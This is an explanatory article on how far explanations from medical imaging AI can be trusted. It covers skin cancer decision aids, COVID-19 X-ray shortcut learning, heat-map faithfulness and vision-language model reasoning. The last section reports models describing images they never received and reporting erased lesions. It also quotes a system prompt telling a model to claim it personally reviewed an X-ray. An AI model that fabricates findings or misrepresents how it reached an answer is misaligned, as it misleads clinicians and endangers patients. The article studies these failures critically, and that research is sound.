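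One version uses unnamed features. An algorithm searches the activity inside the network for a small number of recurring patterns, eight in the demonstration, which are labelled "Feature 1" to "Feature 8" on the screen. As with the penguin prototypes, the user has to guess what each pattern stands for. The other version looks for 12 named features that dermatologists already use, such as "atypical pigment network" and "blue whitish veil". The team taught the program each named feature using 50 images with the feature and 50 without.

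Both versions replace the last step of the original network with the weight-of-evidence calculation. The displayed weights therefore determine the model's answer, so they are more likely to be faithful than a heat map made afterwards. The steps that detect the features remain as opaque as before.

Le and colleagues tested the models on 140 images and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. With the best of three networks, the original network scored 80 out of 100, the version with unnamed features 81, and the version with named features 79. Seven features were enough to match the original, which uses 2,048.

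This mainly shows that the labels are accurate, although Le and colleagues take it as a sign that the evidence is accurate. In the Bochum experiment, the labels were also much better than the map. The skin images had no record of which features they contained, so the team had to train the detectors for the named features on a different collection and could not count how often an area marked "blue whitish veil" contained one.

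*Domain 2* also lists a feature called "Lines (Hair)", although hair is not a sign of skin cancer. A doctor given only a recommendation would probably never know if it relied on hair, but here she can see the feature's weight and disregard it.

### Trying it on people

The Melbourne group behind EvaSkan first tested hypothesis-driven support on house prices. It recruited 302 members of the public online and asked them to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group of participants got the model's recommendation with an explanation, another got only the explanation, and a third could look up evidence for and against each price range.

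| Support | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Explanation only | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against each range | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

The group with evidence on every price range had the lowest Brier score, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes, by a small but statistically significant margin. Withholding the recommendation seems to have been what reduced over-reliance, since people who saw only the explanation resisted the model's mistakes as well as this group did. The evidence on each range helped people use the model when it was right.

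It is less clear how these results would carry over to a good classifier, because an experiment in which the model is wrong half the time favours the method that makes people more sceptical. Compared with a recommendation, evidence for each range cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and with correct ones by about 7. Even if everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction then found the right answer, the recommendation would lead to more correct answers overall once the model was wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

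The group then asked 95 other people to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" supported it, and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant who could look up the evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

Other experiments give the approach mixed support. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2025) found no significant improvement in people's decisions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of help for people labelling items. When the model was wrong, showing them its evidence, reasoning and judgement cut their odds of a correct label by more than half compared with no help. When the judgement was left out, the harm was not statistically significant. This fits Miller's argument only loosely, because the largest non-significant effect was nearly as big as the smallest significant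 one.

None of these experiments tested doctors on medical images. Recommendations with explanations can help doctors diagnose from such images. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists made more accurate diagnoses with explained AI predictions than with the predictions alone. Evaluative AI would have to do better than explained recommendations to justify replacing them.

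The Melbourne group's skin cancer study, described in *Domain 2*, has three parts: questions about the participant's background, diagnosis tasks with both kinds of support, and an interview. According to the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, participants in the hypothesis-driven tasks set seven sliders to show how likely they think each diagnosis is, but do not have to look at the evidence for all seven. A participant who checks the evidence only for the diagnosis she favours could therefore miss stronger evidence for another. In the interview, participants are asked whether they looked at the marked areas or the weights, and whether they found evidence of their own in the image. *Domain 2* gives the questions but no results.

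### The extra effort

Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort than accepting an answer. He cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they saw a recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance but didn't significantly improve their performance. Participants also liked this method least of those they tried.

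He replies that evaluative AI lets people choose what to examine and follows the way they already make decisions, so they may be more willing to engage with it. A system can also save effort by hiding unlikely diagnoses. The house-price experiment gives this reply some support, because all three groups took about 18 minutes. But the experiment had only three hypotheses, while a doctor using EvaSkan has seven.

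*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, describes evidence that is easy to check. A graph marks the five-second segments of a recording that the model classifies as high-risk. Clinicians can rewatch those segments as often as they like and compare the prediction with their own assessment. Evidence in a photograph of a lesion should be similarly easy to check, since a doctor needs only a moment to look at a marked border.

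### Correcting the evidence

EvaSkan gives a doctor no way to correct it if she decides that a lesion's border is not irregular. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that allows such corrections. It uses a concept bottleneck model, which estimates seven features of the lesion, such as its pigment network and streaks, and then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. When the doctor changes an estimate, the suggested diagnoses change too.

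She can also mark a suspicious area and ask the program to suggest what it might be. In the printed example, melanoma appears among the suggestions only after the user has refined the evidence. She can drag a missing diagnosis into the list and move evidence from "supporting" to "contradicting". Blue dots show evidence she has confirmed, and grey dots show unchecked evidence.

Correcting one finding can change a diagnosis substantially. Suppose the program in the invented example was wrong about the uniform colour, and the lesion has several colours. On the same figures, 70 per cent of melanomas and 40 per cent of other lesions lack a uniform colour, a ratio of 1.75. Combined with the border evidence, this gives a factor of 7, so the probability of melanoma is 44 per cent instead of 18.

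The same freedom makes it easy for a doctor to get the answer she wants. Zheng and colleagues describe diagnosis as a loop in which people collect evidence and add hypotheses until one explains the evidence well enough to pass a threshold. A doctor who is already convinced of a diagnosis could keep adjusting the features until it passes, and the program's result would then match her view because of her own changes. The blue dots would at least show a colleague which evidence came from her. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with dermatologists, and such a test should record how often the corrections are right.

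### DiagramNet tests its own hypotheses

*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that the machine generate and test the hypotheses, so that the user only has to acknowledge the result. Its system, DiagramNet, works on heart sounds, not images.

A faulty heart valve can cause a murmur, and how the murmur's loudness changes helps doctors identify the problem. The murmur of a narrowed aortic valve swells and then fades, while that of a leaking mitral valve stays level. Doctors draw these patterns as simple shapes made of straight lines. DiagramNet takes one second of sound, finds the murmur and makes an initial prediction. It then fits the typical shape for each of four diseases to the murmur, compares the fits, and combines the result with its initial prediction to make a diagnosis. It diagnosed 96.8 per cent of the test recordings correctly, compared with 86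 per cent for an ordinary network.

These steps follow Peirce's account of inquiry quite closely, but one of the tests is circular. The shape for mitral stenosis, a narrowing of the mitral valve, is so flexible that it also fits the murmurs of mitral valve prolapse. The system tells the two apart by timing, since the murmur of mitral stenosis occurs while the heart is filling and the other while it is contracting. But DiagramNet bases the timing on its first prediction instead of measuring it separately, recording "filling" if that prediction was mitral stenosis and "contracting" if it was anything else. So when it rules out mitral stenosis because of the timing, it is relying on that same prediction.

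Lim and colleagues tested the explanations with seven medical students, who diagnosed 40 cases in total. The students were right in 32 cases before seeing the AI's diagnosis and in 36 afterwards. They trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with a murmur diagram, but in only 5 of 13 with a heat map over a plot of the sound's pitch. The team used only cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly, so trusting it was always the right choice. One student had thought a murmur was level and noticed that it rose and fell only after seeing the outline drawn over it, but a wrong outline might have been just as persuasive.

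For skin cancer, Lim and colleagues suggest drawing the outline of a lesion, folding it along an axis and measuring the area where the two halves do not overlap. If that area exceeded a threshold, the system would classify the lesion as asymmetrical and show the drawing as the reason. They have not built this version. A doctor could check the drawing, but developers would still have to write every hypothesis by hand, as they did for the heart, and the system could not suggest a disease they had left out.

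### Evidence from a fallible model

Evidence for and against a diagnosis can come from the same model as a recommendation and contain the same mistakes, even though it looks more neutral. In the house-price experiment, misleading evidence led people to the wrong answer even without a recommendation. Skin cancer models also make many mistakes. EMJ's *Skin Cancer Diagnosis AI Falls Short of Experts* describes a comparison of three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 realistic cases, in which the AI could outperform less experienced clinicians but not expert dermatologists.

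Miller answers that the doctor makes the final decision and combines the evidence with what she knows. This works better for the findings than for their weights. She can see whether a border is irregular, but she can't tell by looking that irregular borders are four times as common in melanomas as in other lesions. That ratio comes from the training images, and it may be wrong for her patients. If 40 per cent of the harmless lesions in her clinic have irregular borders, instead of 20 per cent, the ratio for the border falls to 2. The two findings in the invented example then cancel out, and the probability of melanoma stays at 10 per cent. To find out which ratio applies, someone would have to count irregular borders among lesions that the clinic has already diagnosed by biopsy.

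## Chest X-ray classifiers whose plausible explanation was wrong

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. The natural explanation was that the networks had learned what the disease does to the lungs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and concluded that most of the networks' success came from shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021).

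### Two collections of films

X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so developers took their positive films from one collection and their negative films from another. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this setup with 408 positive films from websites and from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital. Hospitals put a small letter on each film to mark the patient's left or right side. If the two collections used different styles of letter, the style alone would predict the label.

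The team built a second data set that looked safer. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films all came from one region of Spain, although from different periods and not all from the same hospital. The team then tested each network on unseen films from the data set it was trained on and on films from the other one.

Each network had an AUROC of about 0.99 on its own data set and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science department, reported that accuracy fell by half, but that would mean an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

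### What each explanation predicts

The network could have scored 0.99 by recognising lung disease or by recognising which collection a film came from. Disease and collection coincided perfectly in the training data, so both explanations predict excellent results on more films from the same collections. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1, and a larger test set of the same kind would not have helped to distinguish them.

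The explanations predict different results at new hospitals, but a third explanation also predicts a drop in performance there. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of the Spanish "positive" patients may have had normal-looking lungs. Even a network that recognised lung disease perfectly would miss those patients.

| Explanation | Same collections | New hospitals | Exchanging the side markers |
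|---|---|---|---|
| It recognises lung disease | High score | Almost as high | Little effect |
| It recognises the collection | High score | Much lower | Large effect, if it uses the markers |
| It recognises lung disease, but the labels differ in meaning | High score | Lower until the labels match | Little effect |

To test the third explanation, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish films, counting a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. The drop remained, as it did when they used simpler networks, which some researchers had thought less prone to learning shortcuts.

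They wrote that this left "the use of spurious correlations as the best explanation". This is inference to the best explanation, which depends on having considered the right rival explanations. It also does not establish which features the networks used, and a network can use both signs of lung disease and shortcuts.

### Changing the films

DeGrave and colleagues next made heat maps. Some highlighted the lungs, which fitted the natural explanation, but many highlighted side markers, arrows, the corners of the film or the diaphragm. Janizek told the Allen School that the system can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when many are examined.

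They also trained generative networks to redraw negative films to look positive, and vice versa. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, as they should, so the films did contain real signs of the disease that a classifier could learn. But the side markers and the brightness of the borders often changed too. The classifiers reliably gave the redrawn films the opposite label, so the changes included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

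To test whether the markers mattered by themselves, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative film. On the negative film, the network's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the probability from about one in a million to about 50 per cent with no change to the lungs. On the positive film, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. That is still a probability of almost 99 per cent, so the network must have been using other features as well. Both changes were larger than almost all of those produced by swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

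Shoulders also tended to be higher in the positive films. When the team moved the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120. These results come from individual films, so they show that a marker or the position of the shoulders can change the output this much, but not how often it does.

The team concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. About half of that performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that also work there. For example, if more men than women in both data sets had COVID-19, a network could gain from recognising the patient's sex. The team trained networks to recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks kept an AUROC above 0.94 even on the other data set. A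 good result at a new hospital therefore does not rule out shortcuts. Nobody measured how much the COVID-19 networks gained from such shortcuts, so "a minority" is an estimate.

### From where to why

Suppose a network labels a film "pneumonia" and its heat map is red over the right lung. A reader who takes the map as support for the diagnosis makes three steps:

1. The map is red over the right lung, so the network used that part of the film.
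2. The network used that part of the film, so it responded to signs of pneumonia there.
3. The network responded to signs of pneumonia, so the patient has pneumonia.

The first step needs a faithful map, and the third needs evidence that the network is accurate. The second is an abduction that people rarely notice making. The map shows where the network found something, and the reader infers what it was. The same area can contain many things other than disease, such as the grain that a portable X-ray machine leaves across the whole image, or a chest drain lying over the lungs. In an example DeGrave gave the Allen School, a system judges that a patient is elderly and infers COVID-19 from that. If it judged age from the lungs, its heat map could look just like that of a system that detected the disease itself.

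A sharper map would not fix this, and neither would a minimal set of pixels sufficient to produce the label, because both give only a location. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a feature like the overall brightness of an image has no location to highlight. Even when a map picks out one object, it can't show which property of the object mattered.

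### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Researchers usually score a heat map by comparing it with where a radiologist would look. Saporta and colleagues built the CheXlocalize benchmark for this, in which radiologists outlined ten findings on 668 chest X-rays. A map scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside the outline. For comparison, other radiologists marked one point for each finding, and overall they did better than all seven heat-map methods in the original test.

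Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used the benchmark to compare three common methods with a network they designed to make its own map. Their network cuts the film into 64 squares, scores each square without seeing the others, and averages the scores. Each square's contribution to the label is therefore known exactly. The design cost almost nothing in accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.907 against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same type. These are the hit rates for some of the findings:

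| Finding | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, unscaled scores | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.376 | 0.246 | 0.217 | 0.269 | 0.972 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.516 | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.482 | 0.510 |
| Lung lesion | 0.216 | 0.284 | 0.354 | 0.564 | 0.850 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.097 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.272 | 0.225 | 0.130 | 0.668 | 0.933 |
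| Average of all ten | 0.376 | 0.325 | 0.303 | 0.485 | 0.814 |

The pneumothorax figures are very uncertain because the benchmark has few such films.

Like the mammogram scores, hit rates measure agreement with experts. MedicalPatchNet is built so that its map accurately shows which squares contributed to the prediction, yet the map's hottest point was outside the experts' outline slightly more than half the time. For an enlarged heart, a radiologist marks the whole heart, while a network may need only part of its edge.

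Wienholt and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a network detects fractures entirely from the side marker, because every film with a fracture has an "R" and every other film an "L". One heat-map method correctly highlights the marker and so never hits a fracture. Another highlights random bits of bone and occasionally hits a fracture, so it scores better on hit rate.

A different kind of test, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness, keeps only the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks how well the network's prediction is preserved. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on chest X-rays in such a test, lower than the 0.683 for randomly chosen pixels. The researchers judged Grad-CAM's maps more focused and easier to interpret than those of methods that scored higher. Their advice to treat the test with caution is reasonable,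 because an X-ray with most of its pixels missing is as unnatural as one with a grey hole in it.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the faithfulness of heat maps without needing to know what a network uses. In their experiment with random weights, several kinds of heat map barely changed. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If an explanation were the same for a network trained on CT scans with random diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, it could not account for the link between scan and diagnosis.

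Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines of objects, failed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the label and which against it, but the bird in the test photograph remained visible in the map, so a viewer might not have noticed the change.

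Passing the test means only that the map depends on what the network learned. A map that passes can still show the feature that decided the label in the wrong place.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would alert someone to a shortcut she had not thought of. They planted a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to the image of every child who had not reached puberty. They kept only networks that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that adding it to other images produced the associated label more than 85 per cent of the time.

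When a film contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it. They were much less reliable for the blur. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks that did not use it, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a network used it as a shortcut.

In the harder case, where films lacked the tag, the team compared maps from networks with and without the shortcut and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone to it. For three of the four methods, the similarity scores on the hand films were only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the team's own scale, so the maps did differ. However, a user normally has only one network and no copy without the shortcut to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, but it too compares networks with and without the shortcut.

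Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 without any explanation and 3 with a heat map, whether or not the team had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only the group given both the warning and an explanation that scored named concepts, including the shortcut, leaned towards rejection, with a median of 2.

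### A plausible map beside a wrong label

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured whether labels with plausible maps are more often correct, which none of the experiments above did. They used two networks trained on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and tested both on other NIH films and on films from Stanford and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the positive labels were wrong, so a warning sign of error would have been useful.

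They measured plausibility as the share of the heat that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heat, the result is 1.5. They then calculated an AUROC for how well this value separated correct positive labels from wrong ones. For comparison, they did the same with the model's margin, the distance between its score and the threshold for a positive label. For the convolutional network with Grad-CAM, the results were:

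| Test films | Heat on the chest | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At two of the three sites, a correct label was no more likely than a wrong one to have a plausible map. Much of the better result in Hanoi reflects which diseases the network reported there. Within a single disease, the typical figure was 0.53. Adding the map to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. It made the detector worse in Hanoi, because plausible maps had been associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but were associated with fewer in Hanoi.

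Both networks passed the randomisation test with Grad-CAM, so the maps depended on what the networks had learned. The measure of plausibility is crude because it counts heat on the wrong lung as plausible, which a radiologist would not. It would take experiments with radiologists to find out whether heat maps help them catch more errors.

### When a heat map exposes a shortcut

Heat maps did help to uncover several of these shortcuts. In 2018, Zech and colleagues used them to find that a pneumonia classifier responded to side markers, and DeGrave and colleagues found the markers partly in the same way. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that their network wrongly labelled as a pneumothorax. All four methods highlighted the chest tube, the same shortcut as in the drain example.

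A heat map helps most when the shortcut is a visible object in one place and someone already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the map from films that contain the suspected object, for the label that the object is thought to predict. DeGrave and colleagues at first suspected only that the networks recognised which collection a film came from, and had no particular marker in mind. They looked at many maps, then exchanged the markers to test whether the networks used them.

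Many documented shortcuts don't meet these conditions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes mammography networks that learned one manufacturer's image characteristics and did worse on other equipment. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists networks that use age, sex or race as unintended predictors, sometimes through image features that people cannot see. Such traces may be spread over the whole image, in which case MedicalPatchNet's exact map would be roughly the same colour everywhere.

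### Looking for shortcuts in newer models

Removing the part of the image where the disease should be can reveal a shortcut without anyone having to guess what it is. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the lungs on chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box over the lungs still reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs.

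Some of this may be legitimate, because fluid can extend beyond the outline of the lungs and an enlarged heart lies between them. Pneumonia is harder to explain that way. The same test on photographs of the retina gave a much more reassuring result. Networks for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, scored 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 without it.

The simplest check for a suspected shortcut is to compare results with and without it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier pneumothorax classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. The second figure is the relevant one for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet. The paper also cites a test of six newer models trained on images and text together, all of which did better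 on films with drains.

Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks). They left its image network unchanged and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at different depths. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for pneumothorax with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier classifier. In the later layers, the probes were more confident about healthy films with drains than about healthy films without them, which the team reads as a sign of a shortcut. But the team trained the probes on films in which drains and pneumothorax occur together, so the probes themselves may have learned the shortcut from information in MedCLIP's layers.

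*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that being able to read the hospital or scanner from a model's internal features does not show that the model relies on it. In one experiment it describes, a researcher filtered out hospital information from UNI, a foundation model for tissue slides. The AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Most of the disease prediction evidently did not depend on the hospital signal. The review cautions that such filtering can also remove useful information, since hospitals differ in how sick their patients are.

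To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change that feature, as with HIPPO. *RoentMod* (2025) does this by editing real chest X-rays, and it found signs that leading models trained on many diseases at once use one disease as a clue to another. Janizek, who also worked on the COVID-19 study, and colleagues automate the search for what to change. For each of some 20,000 words, their method finds the corresponding pattern of activity inside a model and calculates how strongly the output responds to it. The researchers then test the highest-ranked words by altering images by hand.

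They first tested the method on artificial images in which a feature such as colour counted against a label during training but appeared with that label in the test images. The method identified the feature's real effect in 92 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 18 per cent for a method that used only correlations between features and outputs. Their method failed on features defined by position, such as top or bottom, which heat maps handle well. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it does not work on commercial models that return only an answer.

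All these comparisons depend on knowing which films contain the suspected feature. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five healthy films that an automatic program had labelled as having no drain, and found a drain in three of them.

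## Reasons written by vision-language models that read scans

The chest X-ray classifiers return a label, and a person has to put the explanation into words. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and replies in text, so it can write the explanation itself. GPT-4o, the reader in the test of the bowel cancer risk model, is one such model. Asked about a chest film, a vision-language model might reply: "Pneumothorax. A thin line runs parallel to the right chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. These findings are best explained by a collapsed lung." This explanation is far more specific than a red patch, but it could still be wrong.

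### How the model writes a diagnosis and a reason

An image encoder first turns the scan into a series of vectors, and a connecting layer converts these into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, calculating each from the image vectors, the question and what it has already written. The wording of a reason can therefore change the diagnosis only if the reason comes first. The reason in the reply above follows the diagnosis, so it can't have contributed to it.

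A vision-language model's written reasons read like abduction because the model learns from radiologists' reports, which are written that way. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes training that reinforces this style. The developers first trained a model on examples of written reasoning, then rewarded it for naming the right abnormalities, keeping to the format and not cutting its reasoning short. None of these rewards depends on whether the reasoning is true. Experts still rated the reasoning as accurate and said it increased their trust. This suggests that the findings described in the reasoning were mostly right, but not that the model used them to choose its labels.

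Some systems fix the diagnosis before the reasoning starts. *KANEx* (2026) gives a vision-language model another network's diagnosis and asks it to describe the abnormalities that support it. *CheXPO* (2025) has a model write explanations from a known answer and a list of findings, as if it were a radiologist looking at the image. In *CXReasonAgent* (2026), separate tools analyse the film and a language model writes up the results, with the instruction "You must behave as if you personally reviewed the chest X-ray image". In Peirce's account of abduction, a reasoner starts from a surprising fact and arrives at a hypothesis, but these systems start from the hypothesis and produce text that presents it as the conclusion.

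### Three ways a reason can fail

The model's reply about the thin line could be wrong because there is no line on the film. The model might instead cite a real finding that doesn't support the diagnosis, such as a slightly enlarged heart as the reason for suspecting a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Or the line could be there and be a good reason to suspect a pneumothorax, but the model was responding to a chest drain.

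A radiologist can catch an invented finding or a bad inference by comparing the text with the scan. This comparison won't reveal the model's reliance on the drain, because everything in the text is true. Only experiments on the model can show that the stated reason, though plausible, is unfaithful to how the model made its prediction.

### Grading GPT-4V's reasons

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) graded a model's reasons separately from its answers. They tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The prompt told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians marked each of the three parts, using the journal's answers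 and explanations.

GPT-4V answered 81.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8 per cent correctly from memory and 95.2 per cent when they could look things up. But GPT-4V gave flawed reasons for 35.5 per cent of its correct answers, or about 60 out of 169. It made mistakes in describing the image for 27.2 per cent of the correct answers, in reasoning for 12.4 per cent and in medical knowledge for 8.9 per cent, and some answers had more than one kind of mistake. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two lesions, photographed from different angles, came from the same disease.

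One physician marked each question, and when others re-marked 34 of them, their marks for the image descriptions agreed only moderately with the originals. The exact share is therefore uncertain, and it applies to a model that is now several generations old. The study also couldn't test faithfulness, because GPT-4V might have chosen an answer from the wording of the question and then described the image perfectly.

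### Answers without the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers depend on the images by withholding them from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on Image Challenge questions, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on questions from the medical journal *JAMA*. Many of these questions include a description of the patient, which may be enough to answer them.

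The researchers therefore picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the images and 37.7 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent without the images, mostly because it refused to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

Gu and colleagues also swapped the images in 40 questions for ones that made a different option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent for GPT-5 and from 80.8 to 47.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They see this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But the models still followed the new image about half the time, and Gu and colleagues concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

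Researchers who read the written reasons of vision-language models found correct answers supported by descriptions of images that the models had never received. They give examples but no count. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by asking models 200 questions about images, in medicine and other fields, without attaching any. On average, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models in the test confidently described the missing image more than 60 per cent of the time. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose images that did not exist, it reported diseases, including melanomas and heart attacks, more often than normal results.

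Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model, which can't process images, on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote reasons that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A correct answer with a detailed reason is therefore weak evidence that a model used the X-ray, since a model can produce both without seeing it. The researchers note that this doesn't show that models ignore the images they do receive.

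Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays (*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, 2026). Four of the models used the X-ray, but did not change about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced it with one that had the opposite label. One of the eight answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed.

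### Erasing the lesion

Withholding or swapping an image changes everything in it at once. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) removed only the lesion. They used a program to fill in the area with artificial tissue, then asked the models whether the finding was present. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. The images included colonoscopies, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and brain scans.

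They tested nine commercial models from late 2026. The table shows how often four of them reported a finding.

| Model | Lesion present | Lesion erased | Unedited image without a lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% |

GPT-6 Astra was about three times as likely to give a positive answer on an image with a lesion as on an ordinary image without one, but only 1.5 times as likely as on an image with the lesion erased. For Gemini 4 Argon, the ratios were about 10 and 2. The comparison with ordinary images probably overstates the models' accuracy, because some of those images showed a different part of the body from the lesion images. The comparison with erased images understates it, because some erasures left traces of the lesion. Two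 specialists who did not know which images had been edited reported the lesion on 16 of the 36 erased images. On the 20 that they accepted as free of it, the nine models together reported it 43 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 32 to 56).

The models did better when the image was a plain grey rectangle. None of the nine reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. Gurram and colleagues' prompt had offered that reply as an option, so the result may not show progress since *Mirage*.

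They summarise dependence on the lesion with a number called the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = share of erased images on which the model does not report the finding − share of control images on which it does not

Here "does not report" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case to a doctor. Scores range from 0, for a model that ignores the lesion, to 1, for a model that depends on it entirely. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on erased images, scored 0.76. But the training had mostly taught it to handle erased images. On 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy pictures, each with one picture showing a polyp and one without from the same video, it scored 0.24, no better than before the training. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra 0.32 on the same pairs.

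Most of these were yes-or-no questions. In a smaller test with open-ended questions on 36 cases, three of the commercial models had gaps of 0.31 to 0.36, so their free text also depended only partly on the lesion. The experiment shows that the best models of late 2026 still often report findings that are not in the image, but it leaves open whether their written reasons describe what produced their answers.

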